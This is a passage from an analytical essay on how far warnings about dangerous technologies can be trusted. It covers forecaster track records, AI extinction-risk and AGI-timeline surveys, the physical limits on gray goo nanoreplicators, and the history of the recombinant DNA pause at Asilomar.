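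The method also requires past measurements, so it can forecast the price of a solar panel but not the date of the first assembler, which has no price history. Trends in AI autonomy have been measured, but only for a few years, which makes τ²/m large for any long-range forecast. A forecast of cost or ability also doesn't predict what people will do with the technology. Joy could have used Farmer and Lafond's formula to estimate roughly when powerful computers would be cheap, but his conclusion depended on what people would then do with them.

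### Scoring the people who gave dates

Ray Kurzweil has probably made more dated predictions than any other living futurist. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers rated 42% of them true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. The figures were 30% and 57% for a second group, recruited through another website. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct.

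Ray Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate over twenty years than over ten. When 34 volunteers rated 105 of his predictions for 2019, they found 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide about the rest, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019*. Many of the failures concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell who was really in the room. Having about a quarter at least weakly true is better than it sounds, because many of the predictions were specific and most people in 1999 would not have thought of them, but Kurzweil believes his record is much better than that.

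Part of the gap between Kurzweil's count and everyone else's comes from the wording of his predictions. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie examines a 2005 prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, it was false. If it meant that small devices would take over much of what computers did, it was true, but it was already nearly true in 2005, when people carried BlackBerry phones. Kurzweil also defended a prediction about displays built into eyeglasses, arguing that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. It is much easier to predict correctly that at least one working example of a technology will exist than that most people will use it, and readers usually assume that a prediction is about widespread use.

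Hit rates also depend on which predictions are included. Of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the volunteers rated as most accurate the one that the "human underclass" would still be an issue. Forecasters can raise their hit rate by adding easy predictions like that. Related predictions can also distort the rate. Ten statements about faster chips will mostly succeed or fail together, so they should not count as ten separate successes.

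In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that Richard Albright had eight experts from a range of scientific fields rate each forecast, and that they judged about 45% of the list accurate. The experts gave their highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, and their lowest to those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser thinks they most likely meant that this share would come true, in which case they were greatly overconfident.

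Forty-five per cent may still be impressive for such a bold list, but there is nothing to compare it with, because nobody asked other informed people in 1967 what they expected. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, gives this as one of seven reasons why we can learn surprisingly little from old forecasts. Another is vagueness. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 could be checked, and it was wrong (the figure was about 370). A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be judged without a definition of "reliable". Forecasters also seldom stated how confident they were, which makes their results hard to assess. If half of a list came true, that is what a forecaster who was 50% sure of each item should have expected, but a poor result for one who was 90% sure.

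Selective memory makes the anecdotes unreliable in both directions. Muehlhauser observes that people who believe in long-range forecasting list forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list embarrassing ones, as Brown and Duguid did against Joy. *The track record of futurists seems fine* tries to avoid this problem by starting with Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction rather than for being right, and then scoring whatever they predicted. The results can depend heavily on who does the choosing and scoring. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, gives the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3% and finds the bestselling trend-spotter John Naisbitt too vague to score.

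Some long-range forecasts have done well. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away, such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a fuller account of the same research, reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that acquired nuclear weapons than to one that didn't. In 25-year forecasts, specialists in nuclear proliferation did so 97% of the time and generalists 89%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

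That is real expertise, and it held up over 25 years. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they suspect that most of the questions were fairly easy. Only a few countries could plausibly have acquired a nuclear bomb, and the specialists knew which. The result also measures how well forecasters rank cases, and a forecaster can rank countries perfectly while giving each one a probability ten times too high. Warnings about replicators usually concern a single event, with nothing to rank it against, and their conclusions depend on how high its probability is.

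### Where Leslie's 30% comes from

Joy quoted John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of human extinction but left out the period. Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World* gave that figure for the next five centuries, and a 30% risk over that time is about 7% per century if it stays constant. The rest of Joy's essay is about the next few decades, so a reader could easily think the risk was much more urgent than Leslie estimated.

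Leslie reached his figure by surveying the dangers he knew of, including nuclear war, engineered diseases, nanotechnology and physics experiments, and then judging their combined risk. He did not calculate it from a model. He also defended the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which he thought should make people raise whatever estimate they started with.

The argument treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion, because humanity dies out soon, or 200 trillion, because it lasts and spreads. If the total is 200 trillion, only one person in a thousand is among the first 200 billion. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a 1% chance would therefore raise it to about 91% after taking into account that they are among the first 200 billion, using Bayes'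 rule (the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence).

Philosophers have disputed this argument for decades. A common reply is that a history with a thousand times as many people also gives any particular person a thousand times as many chances to exist. If that counts as evidence for the longer history, it exactly cancels the argument's support for a shorter one. Even if the argument is sound, it uses no facts about nanotechnology, microbes or robots, so it cannot support Joy's claim that these technologies in particular are dangerous. Without the argument, Leslie's 30% estimate rests on his own informed judgment.

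### The 2022 tournament

The most serious attempt to improve on individual opinions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions about world events, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then in teams, and debated them with each other. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Participants could not be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so on such questions the organisers rewarded them for predicting what the others would say.

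The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts disagreed with one another, as a quarter of them gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

*The Extinction Tournament* explains that debate was supposed to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce a shared answer, but for most risks the two groups did not reach one. The organisers wrote that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. In a follow-up study, they traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. A critic in *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* considers the long-range numbers more like an opinion poll than a set of forecasts. The comparison seems fair, although the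 people polled had spent months on the question and had heard the best arguments against their own view.

By mid-2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But as individuals they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the extended trend. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which suits a simple rule, but the result is still some evidence for relying on trends over experts at short range.

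Both groups expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
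| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four surprises had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they do not count as four independent mistakes. The forecasters overestimated progress in other areas, so they were not simply underrating technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.

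The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose extinction estimates to trust, but participants who did well on the 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who did badly. The experts were less surprised by the outcomes of the AI questions, which might be a reason to prefer their estimate of 3%. But those questions tested knowledge of how fast AI improves, not of whether it will kill everyone. The estimates are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

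### What has already been overtaken

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under its strict definition, an AGI system must be on sale, outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a human worker. The median expert expected such a system in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

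Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' estimates imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The middle half of the distribution runs from 2039 to 2065, so the single year greatly overstates the forecast's precision. The panel was also predicting when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

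The same survey shows how quickly shorter-term forecasts can go out of date. Respondents predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest such task was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, covering more than four fifths of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year.

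A mathematical advance that the panel thought unlikely before 2030 has already happened. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a median estimate of 60% by 2040. The most optimistic quarter said 81% and the most pessimistic quarter 30%, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, and Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, gives 20% for 2030. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the community that maintains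 Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the proof alone does not show that the panel was wrong. But forecasters had already underestimated how fast AI would improve on the Olympiad and the software tasks, and the proof fits that pattern, so it would be reasonable to move the panel's AGI dates earlier. How much earlier is less clear, because the definition of AGI requires a system to do the work of every profession, and one that can prove a great theorem may still fail at the ordinary work of many.

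Forecasters' revisions are also an unsteady guide. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a number of prominent forecasters and finds that only one moved his date earlier in 2025, while everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A forecaster who had already accounted for the likely news should be as ready to move a date later as earlier. When forecasters all move one way and then all move back, they are probably responding to the latest models and to each other.

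### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government that limits people's freedom because of a probability estimate must explain where the estimate came from. An insurer can use records of past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids by counting small ones and applying physics. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as guesses, even though they look like measurements.

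They also argue that a good record on other questions cannot show that a forecaster estimates tiny risks accurately. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. The two would differ so rarely on ordinary questions that telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another. Someone who greatly exaggerates tiny risks could therefore have an excellent reputation.

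The arithmetic is right when questions of all likelihoods are mixed together, but a tester can choose only questions about unlikely events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts are suspect, because that would occur only about 5% of the time if the 1% were correct. So a tester can detect exaggerated estimates of small risks, at least for risks that come in large numbers. It is harder to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's other point, that someone who is well calibrated about rare bankruptcies or earthquakes may still know nothing about extinction.

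Two of their other claims look weaker than they did in 2024. They wrote that if any estimates deserve weight, forecasting specialists' do, but when the tournament's forecasts were later checked, the superforecasters had done no better than the experts overall and worse on AI. They also listed reasons why estimates may be too high, such as the tendency of worried people to take up AI safety or forecasting. They set aside reasons why estimates may be too low because they thought the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. This is a political position, and it doesn't make the true risk any smaller. Since then, the errors that could be checked have mostly come from underestimating AI.

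In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that probabilities are useful for policy even when the event is rare or unique. She discloses an interest in the answer, since she works for the forecasting site Metaculus. She recommends adding numbers to scenarios and qualitative predictions, partly because numbers make it possible to hold people to account. "A serious risk" can mean 1% to one official and 40% to another, and neither will discover the disagreement until they have to choose a policy.

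A government that decides how to respond to a danger relies on some estimate of its probability, even if it refuses to give a number. Doing nothing implies that the risk is too small to justify acting, while banning a technology implies that it is large enough. If the estimate is unstated, nobody can examine or dispute it. Stating the number doesn't make the guess any better informed, and an official who writes down 3% may come to treat it as a measurement. Giving a range with the reasons for it would be more honest than giving a single figure.

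How precise a risk estimate a government needs depends on what it is deciding. A doctoral researcher commenting on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus recommends first working out how high the risk would have to be to change the decision. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% both justify it. If the threshold is 1%, only the experts' estimate does, and the choice depends on a disagreement that months of paid argument failed to resolve.

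Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to favor policies that do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible, which don't require an estimate of that risk. But they also reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and they give no number for it.

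## Gray goo and the limits on runaway nanomachines

Physics limits what runaway nanomachines could do, and since 1986 engineers and chemists have quantified some of those limits, although there is no existing trend to extrapolate to gray goo.

Drexler called his proposed machine an assembler. It would build objects by holding reactive molecules in the right position until they bonded. He pointed to living cells as evidence that this was possible. In cells, ribosomes (molecular machines that follow genetic instructions) build the proteins a cell needs to copy itself. He thought engineers could improve on evolution by using sturdier materials, such as diamond. According to Baum (2003) in *Nanotechnology*, Drexler hoped in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers would manufacture without pollution, give people near-immortality and open the solar system to settlement.

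An assembler that could build anything could also build another assembler, and if it could live on ordinary organic matter, it would compete with living things. Besides his artificial "bacteria", Drexler imagined artificial plants with inedible leaves that crowded out real plants. He thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to start such a takeover. He said the goo need not be gray or gooey, because the name was meant to suggest that something could outcompete all life and still be less interesting than crabgrass.

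### Sixty-nine billion copies in ten hours

Drexler estimated that a replicator's parts, including a simple computer, would total less than 150 million atoms. In the passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, he raised the figure to a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, a machine of that size would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one replicator would have become about 69 billion.

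If the atoms are mostly carbon, each replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the sum continues like this:

| Time | Doublings | Total mass of replicators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 1.4 milligrams |
| 15 hours | 55 | about 1 kilogram |
| 18 hours | 65 | about 1 tonne |
| 30 hours | 108 | about as much as all living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | about as much as the Earth |

The arithmetic is correct, but Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals. If the bottle holds a kilogram of them, growth ends after about 15 hours. Drexler himself wrote that the bottle would run dry. To keep multiplying, the replicators would have to get out and break down leaves, wood and soil. This is much harder than assembling ready-made parts, and the 1,000-second copying time doesn't account for it.

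The comparison with bacteria also makes gray goo seem more plausible than it is. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo points out that no bacterium is self-sufficient, because each depends on other organisms for food. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows very slowly, and that more self-sufficient replicators probably copy themselves more slowly.

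Heat would also limit runaway replication. Drexler later estimated that building a kilogram of diamond-like material would release about 100 megajoules. A kilogram of replicators that doubled every 1,000 seconds would therefore give off about 100 kilowatts, roughly the output of 40 electric kettles. In a bottle, this heat would boil the chemicals long before the replicators used them up.

The calculation also assumes that every copy works. Suppose a machine needs all its billion atoms in the right places and each placement has a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong. About 37% of the copies then work, and the doubling time rises from 1,000 seconds to about 2,200. If errors are ten times as common, only one copy in 22,000 works. A replicator would then have to build for more than eight months, on average, to produce one working copy. If it broke down sooner, R would be below 1 and the population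 would die out. A sensible design would tolerate some errors, as living cells do, but nobody knows how many.

### How fast machines could eat the biosphere

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out what might happen if self-replicating nanomachines escaped into the environment. He used the term "global ecophagy" for the conversion of all life on the Earth's surface into machines. Hal Finney had several objections to the paper, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) he thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate conducted in generalities.

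Freitas began with the most dangerous machine he thought plausible, which had 70 million atoms and copied itself in 100 seconds. At that speed, the machine and its copies would use up all the carbon in living things in three hours, after about 109 doublings. He then looked for things that would slow it down.

Distance was one limit. Machines this small drift on the wind at perhaps 10 metres a second, so they would need more than three weeks to reach the other side of the world from a single release site. An attacker could avoid this delay by releasing them at thousands of sites at once, but an accident would normally start at only one.

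Heat was a tighter limit. The Earth gets rid of extra heat by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates is

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

where A is the Earth's surface area, T its absolute temperature, σ a physical constant and ε a number close to 1 that describes how well the surface radiates. If the surface warms by 4 °C, it radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more, roughly 500 times as much power as humanity uses. Once the replicators give off that much heat, they can't speed up without warming the planet further. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, because there is twice as much to build with the same power. The last doubling takes about half of the total time.

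Freitas calculated how long that last doubling would take at different temperatures. His model leaves out the greenhouse effect and starts from a mean temperature of 8 °C, although the real mean is about 15 °C.

| Mean surface temperature | Last doubling if building releases 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling if it releases 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
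| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas's best-known result, that a conversion which warms the Earth by about 4 °C would take roughly 20 months, comes from the 19-month figure in the top row. It needs two corrections, one that lengthens the time and one that shortens it. The 19 months cover only the last doubling, so by his own reasoning the whole process would take about twice as long. But the figure also implies that the machines release about 5 × 10²³ joules in that doubling, about five times the heat that Freitas calculates would come from burning the entire biosphere. Machines living on biomass could not get that much energy from it. They could also use sunlight, but sunlight warms the planet anyway. At 10¹⁶ watts, the Earth would need only about four months to shed the 10²³ joules available from biomass. "Between a few months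 and a few years" is therefore a better summary than 20 months.

The faster replicators consume the biosphere, the easier they are to detect. Converting it within days would release as much energy as burning every living thing, and infrared satellites would almost certainly detect the heat. Replicators that stayed cool enough to escape notice would need many years, during which plants would grow back. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all biomass every year just to outpace regrowth.

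### Physics and assumed designs

The amount of carbon and energy in living things and the rate at which a warm planet radiates heat come from measurements and well-tested physics, and they apply to any machine. The figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram is a guess about engineering. Drexler thought a nearly perfect process might release a thousand times less heat, and the right-hand column of the table shows the limit in that case. Freitas doubted that early designs would be much more efficient than living things, which use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. He is probably right, but later designs could still be much more efficient.

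Limits based on scarce elements depend even more on the design. The published designs contain 4% to 8% sulphur, while the human body contains 0.2%, so replicators might take up to 41 times longer to collect enough of it. But an engineer who wanted a fast replicator would try to leave the sulphur out.

Freitas also concluded that people could detect every scenario early, but one of his examples makes this doubtful. He describes solar-powered dust that floats in the air and takes its carbon from carbon dioxide. In the worst case, it would block out the sun in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect the dust when it covered 1% of the sky, and people would then have about three and a half hours before it covered the whole sky. Better dust detectors would give more warning, but somebody would have to build and install them first. His proposed defence is a fleet of nanorobots that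 would drag a net through the whole atmosphere in a day, which requires technology as advanced as the attacker's, which nobody has.

The heat limit is also less reassuring against a deliberate attack. Freitas describes machines that multiply unnoticed, then stop copying themselves and start to destroy. They could do terrible damage without converting the biosphere, so they might never produce enough heat to be detected from space. He thought the most immediate danger was a simple replicator that ate one uniform material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in roads, because it would not have to digest many different materials.

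Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building free-living artificial replicators, continuous infrared monitoring of the Earth and a long-term research programme on defences. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he and Ralph Merkle, like Max More, expected a ban on the whole field to fail. They added that it would mostly hold back people working on defences. Joy objected to Freitas's proposed defence as he had to Drexler's.

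### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Everything so far assumes that an assembler can exist. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), thought it could not. His 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, explained that in an ordinary reaction five to 15 atoms move in a precise pattern within about a nanometre, a billionth of a metre. To control the result, he argued, an assembler would need a finger for each atom. The fingers would be too fat to fit into the space because they are made of atoms too. They would also be too sticky, because an atom tends to bond to whatever is holding it and may not come off.

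Smalley recognized what such machines could do if they worked. In his own doubling calculation, he assumed a machine a thousand times faster than Drexler's and got a billion billion copies in a minute.

Drexler replied to Smalley in an open letter, which Baum published in 2003 with three further letters between them. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would use mechanosynthesis, guiding whole reactive molecules into place while chemical bonds held each molecule's atoms together. He argued that assemblers could work without fingers, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

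Smalley focused on the enzymes. They work in water, he wrote, and chemistry in water can't produce steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. An assembler that needed water would be limited to roughly what living things can make, and one that didn't would rely on a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Machinery would bring molecules together only where a reaction was wanted, which would prevent most unwanted reactions, and he expected errors to be as rare as they are in a computer's switches. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

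Drexler won the argument about fingers, because Smalley had refuted a design that Drexler had not proposed. Experiments were also already weakening Smalley's claim about stickiness. In 2003, researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical contact alone. Smalley's argument about water was also too strong, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. Drexler said in a letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water.

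Smalley's last point has held up much better. To build a copy of itself, an assembler needs many reactions that work almost every time, and Drexler could cite calculations for them but no working system. The New Atlantis (2004) defended him, arguing that no one had been able to sustain a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology. That is a fair reply to the claim that assemblers could never work, but a design that no one has refuted may still fail when someone tries to build it.

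The dispute also had little to do with replication itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that both finger problems are objections to mechanosynthesis. Bacteria replicate without mechanosynthesis, so even if Smalley was entirely right, his objections would rule out only replicators that depend on it.

Both men appealed to fear. Smalley had read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom thought self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children". He may have been right about the children, but their fear does not affect whether the machines would work. Drexler wrote that a country which failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming itself. Both also had interests at stake. Smalley was a leading advocate of public funding for nanotechnology and worried that talk of its dangers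 would reduce support for it, while Drexler chaired an institute founded on his own ideas.

### Factories that stay where they are

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". They proposed a factory small enough to fit on a desk, with its molecular machinery fixed in place. Such a factory could make the parts for another, so production could still grow exponentially. But each new factory would need purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside. A factory left in a forest would have none of these and could not run, so its R would be zero.

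This design is the basis for Drexler's later view that manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called the alternative simpler and more efficient. A free-living replicator has to carry its own computer, find and digest its own food, and protect itself from the weather. None of this improves the product, so he saw no incentive to build one. Drexler and Phoenix therefore thought that gray goo could only result from a deliberate and difficult project. They were more concerned about other deliberate abuse of the technology, such as new weapons.

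This is a large retreat from the 1986 warning about a laboratory accident, and the reasoning is good. A car does not turn into a wild animal by mistake, because it has none of the parts it would need to live in the woods. Freitas, who took the danger seriously enough to want a moratorium, also thought such a replicator was highly unlikely to arise solely by accident.

The claim about incentives is weaker, because it covers only people who want to make products. Some people wrote computer viruses in the 1980s and 1990s for fun or to show off, and a government might want a replicator as a weapon or a threat. The factory design Phoenix and Drexler describe makes accidents very unlikely, but it protects much less against deliberate misuse. Anyone with access to such a factory would already have machinery that can place molecules precisely, which would make a replicator easier to build.

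### What the official reviews found

In July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering finished an inquiry into nanotechnology for the British government. They found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and they advised regulators to concentrate on more pressing matters, such as whether tiny particles in ordinary products are toxic. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) took much the same view a month later, calling visions of gray goo "probably wide of the mark". These expert estimates about the near future look correct more than 20 years later, but they did not establish that such machines were impossible.

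The US Congress asked the National Research Council to study feasibility. The council's committee held a workshop in February 2005 and published its report, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. It sided with neither Drexler nor Smalley. The committee judged that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such a system would eventually be able to perform, how often it would make mistakes, how fast it would work or how much energy it would waste.

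The earlier conclusions depend on those quantities. Drexler's estimate of ten hours depends on an assumed speed and error rate, Freitas's estimate of months on an assumed energy use, and Smalley's answer of "never" on the assumption that only a few reactions are possible. If the committee was right, all three were more confident than the evidence justified.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded, welcomed the report because it called for experiments. But according to the passage the institute quotes, experiments to support the predictions also did not appear to exist. This is a criticism of the theory's supporters at least as much as of its opponents.

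### What laboratories can build now

Researchers have been able to move single atoms since 1989, when physicists at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2016 a group in Delft stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of about 8,000 gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. In 2025 Silicon Quantum Computing, a company in Sydney, described an 11-qubit quantum processor based on phosphorus atoms that its engineers placed in silicon with a scanning microscope.

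These achievements are remarkable, but they depend on large, slow laboratory microscopes. At one atom a second, which would be quick for such a microscope, building Drexler's billion-atom replicator would take 32 years, not the 1,000 seconds he had assumed. The microscopes also handle only a few kinds of atom on carefully prepared surfaces, usually in a vacuum and often at very low temperatures.

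In 2013 chemists in Manchester built a molecular machine, a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a thread, picks up amino acids and joins them in order, much as a ribosome does. It took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds about 20 a second.

The closest thing to a nonliving nanoscale replicator is made of DNA. In 2017 researchers at New York University made tiny DNA rafts that act as templates for new rafts. The number of copies nearly doubled with every cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light, and passed 7 million after 24 cycles. By 2023 the group had built a DNA robot about 100 nanometres across that could grip parts, line them up for joining and make copies of itself. Artificial nanomachines that replicate exponentially therefore already exist. But the researchers supply the DNA parts and control every cycle, and copying stops when they switch off the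 lamp, so these systems are much closer to Phoenix and Drexler's factory than to gray goo.

As of late 2026, nobody has built a machine that makes its own parts from simple chemicals and assembles them into a working copy, even with a laboratory to support it. Gray goo would have to do this outdoors, using whatever material it landed on.

### What is left of the warning

The weakest claim is the original scenario, in which one accident turns the living world to dust within days. A machine carried by the wind from one site would spread too slowly, and one that used anything like 100 megajoules per kilogram would give off enough heat for any infrared satellite to detect. A defender of the scenario has to assume almost perfect energy efficiency and a faster way to spread, and then explain how a machine with both could arise by accident. Smalley's finger argument also fails, because it addresses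 a different kind of machine from the one proposed.

Drexler's warning became much narrower. He first warned that any work on replicating assemblers might cause an accident, but his later concern was a weapon that someone would have to build deliberately. That calls for different precautions, since careful laboratory procedures don't stop someone who means to do harm.

No one has tested whether an assembler can work, or whether the defences Freitas designed against it would. The absence of an assembler after forty years is only weak evidence that one can't be built, because few people have seriously tried. A more informative experiment would be to try to make a molecular tool that builds a second working tool from simple chemicals, which then builds a third. If a well-funded group tried this for ten years and found only a handful of reliable reactions, Smalley's doubts would look justified.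 If it succeeded, researchers could measure the error rate, speed and waste heat, and use measured values in Drexler's calculation.

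## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Nobody can test the gray goo scenario, because nobody can build an assembler. Bacteria are replicators that already exist, and biologists have issued two major warnings about altering them. In 1974 they warned about gut bacteria carrying genes from other species, and within five years researchers had tested much of that concern. In 2024 a group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Fully testing that warning would require making them, which the group wants to prevent.

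### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1974 the technique was about two years old, and its standard host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*. According to Time's *Doomsday*, colleagues wondered whether such bacteria might plant a "slow-ticking cancer time bomb" in people's intestines, and Berg cancelled the experiment. The phrase is an emotional appeal, but the warning depends on claims that can be checked. The bacteria would have to survive in the gut, and the viral genes would have to get out of them and into human cells.

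In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in Science asking researchers everywhere to postpone some experiments, including any that put genes from animal tumour viruses into bacteria. They had no evidence that these experiments were dangerous.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. In her study of the meeting, Katja Grace gives cancer-causing gut bacteria as a prominent example of what people feared. The participants ended the general pause, kept the ban on the most worrying experiments and proposed precautions for the rest. One was biological containment, which meant using bacteria too disabled to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules along these lines. The scientists thought they had calmed the public, but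 Time reports that newspapers responded with scare headlines.

Asilomar has since become a standard example of scientists governing themselves. But in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says that nobody started writing guidelines until the lawyers brought up liability.

### Feeding the bacteria to people and mice

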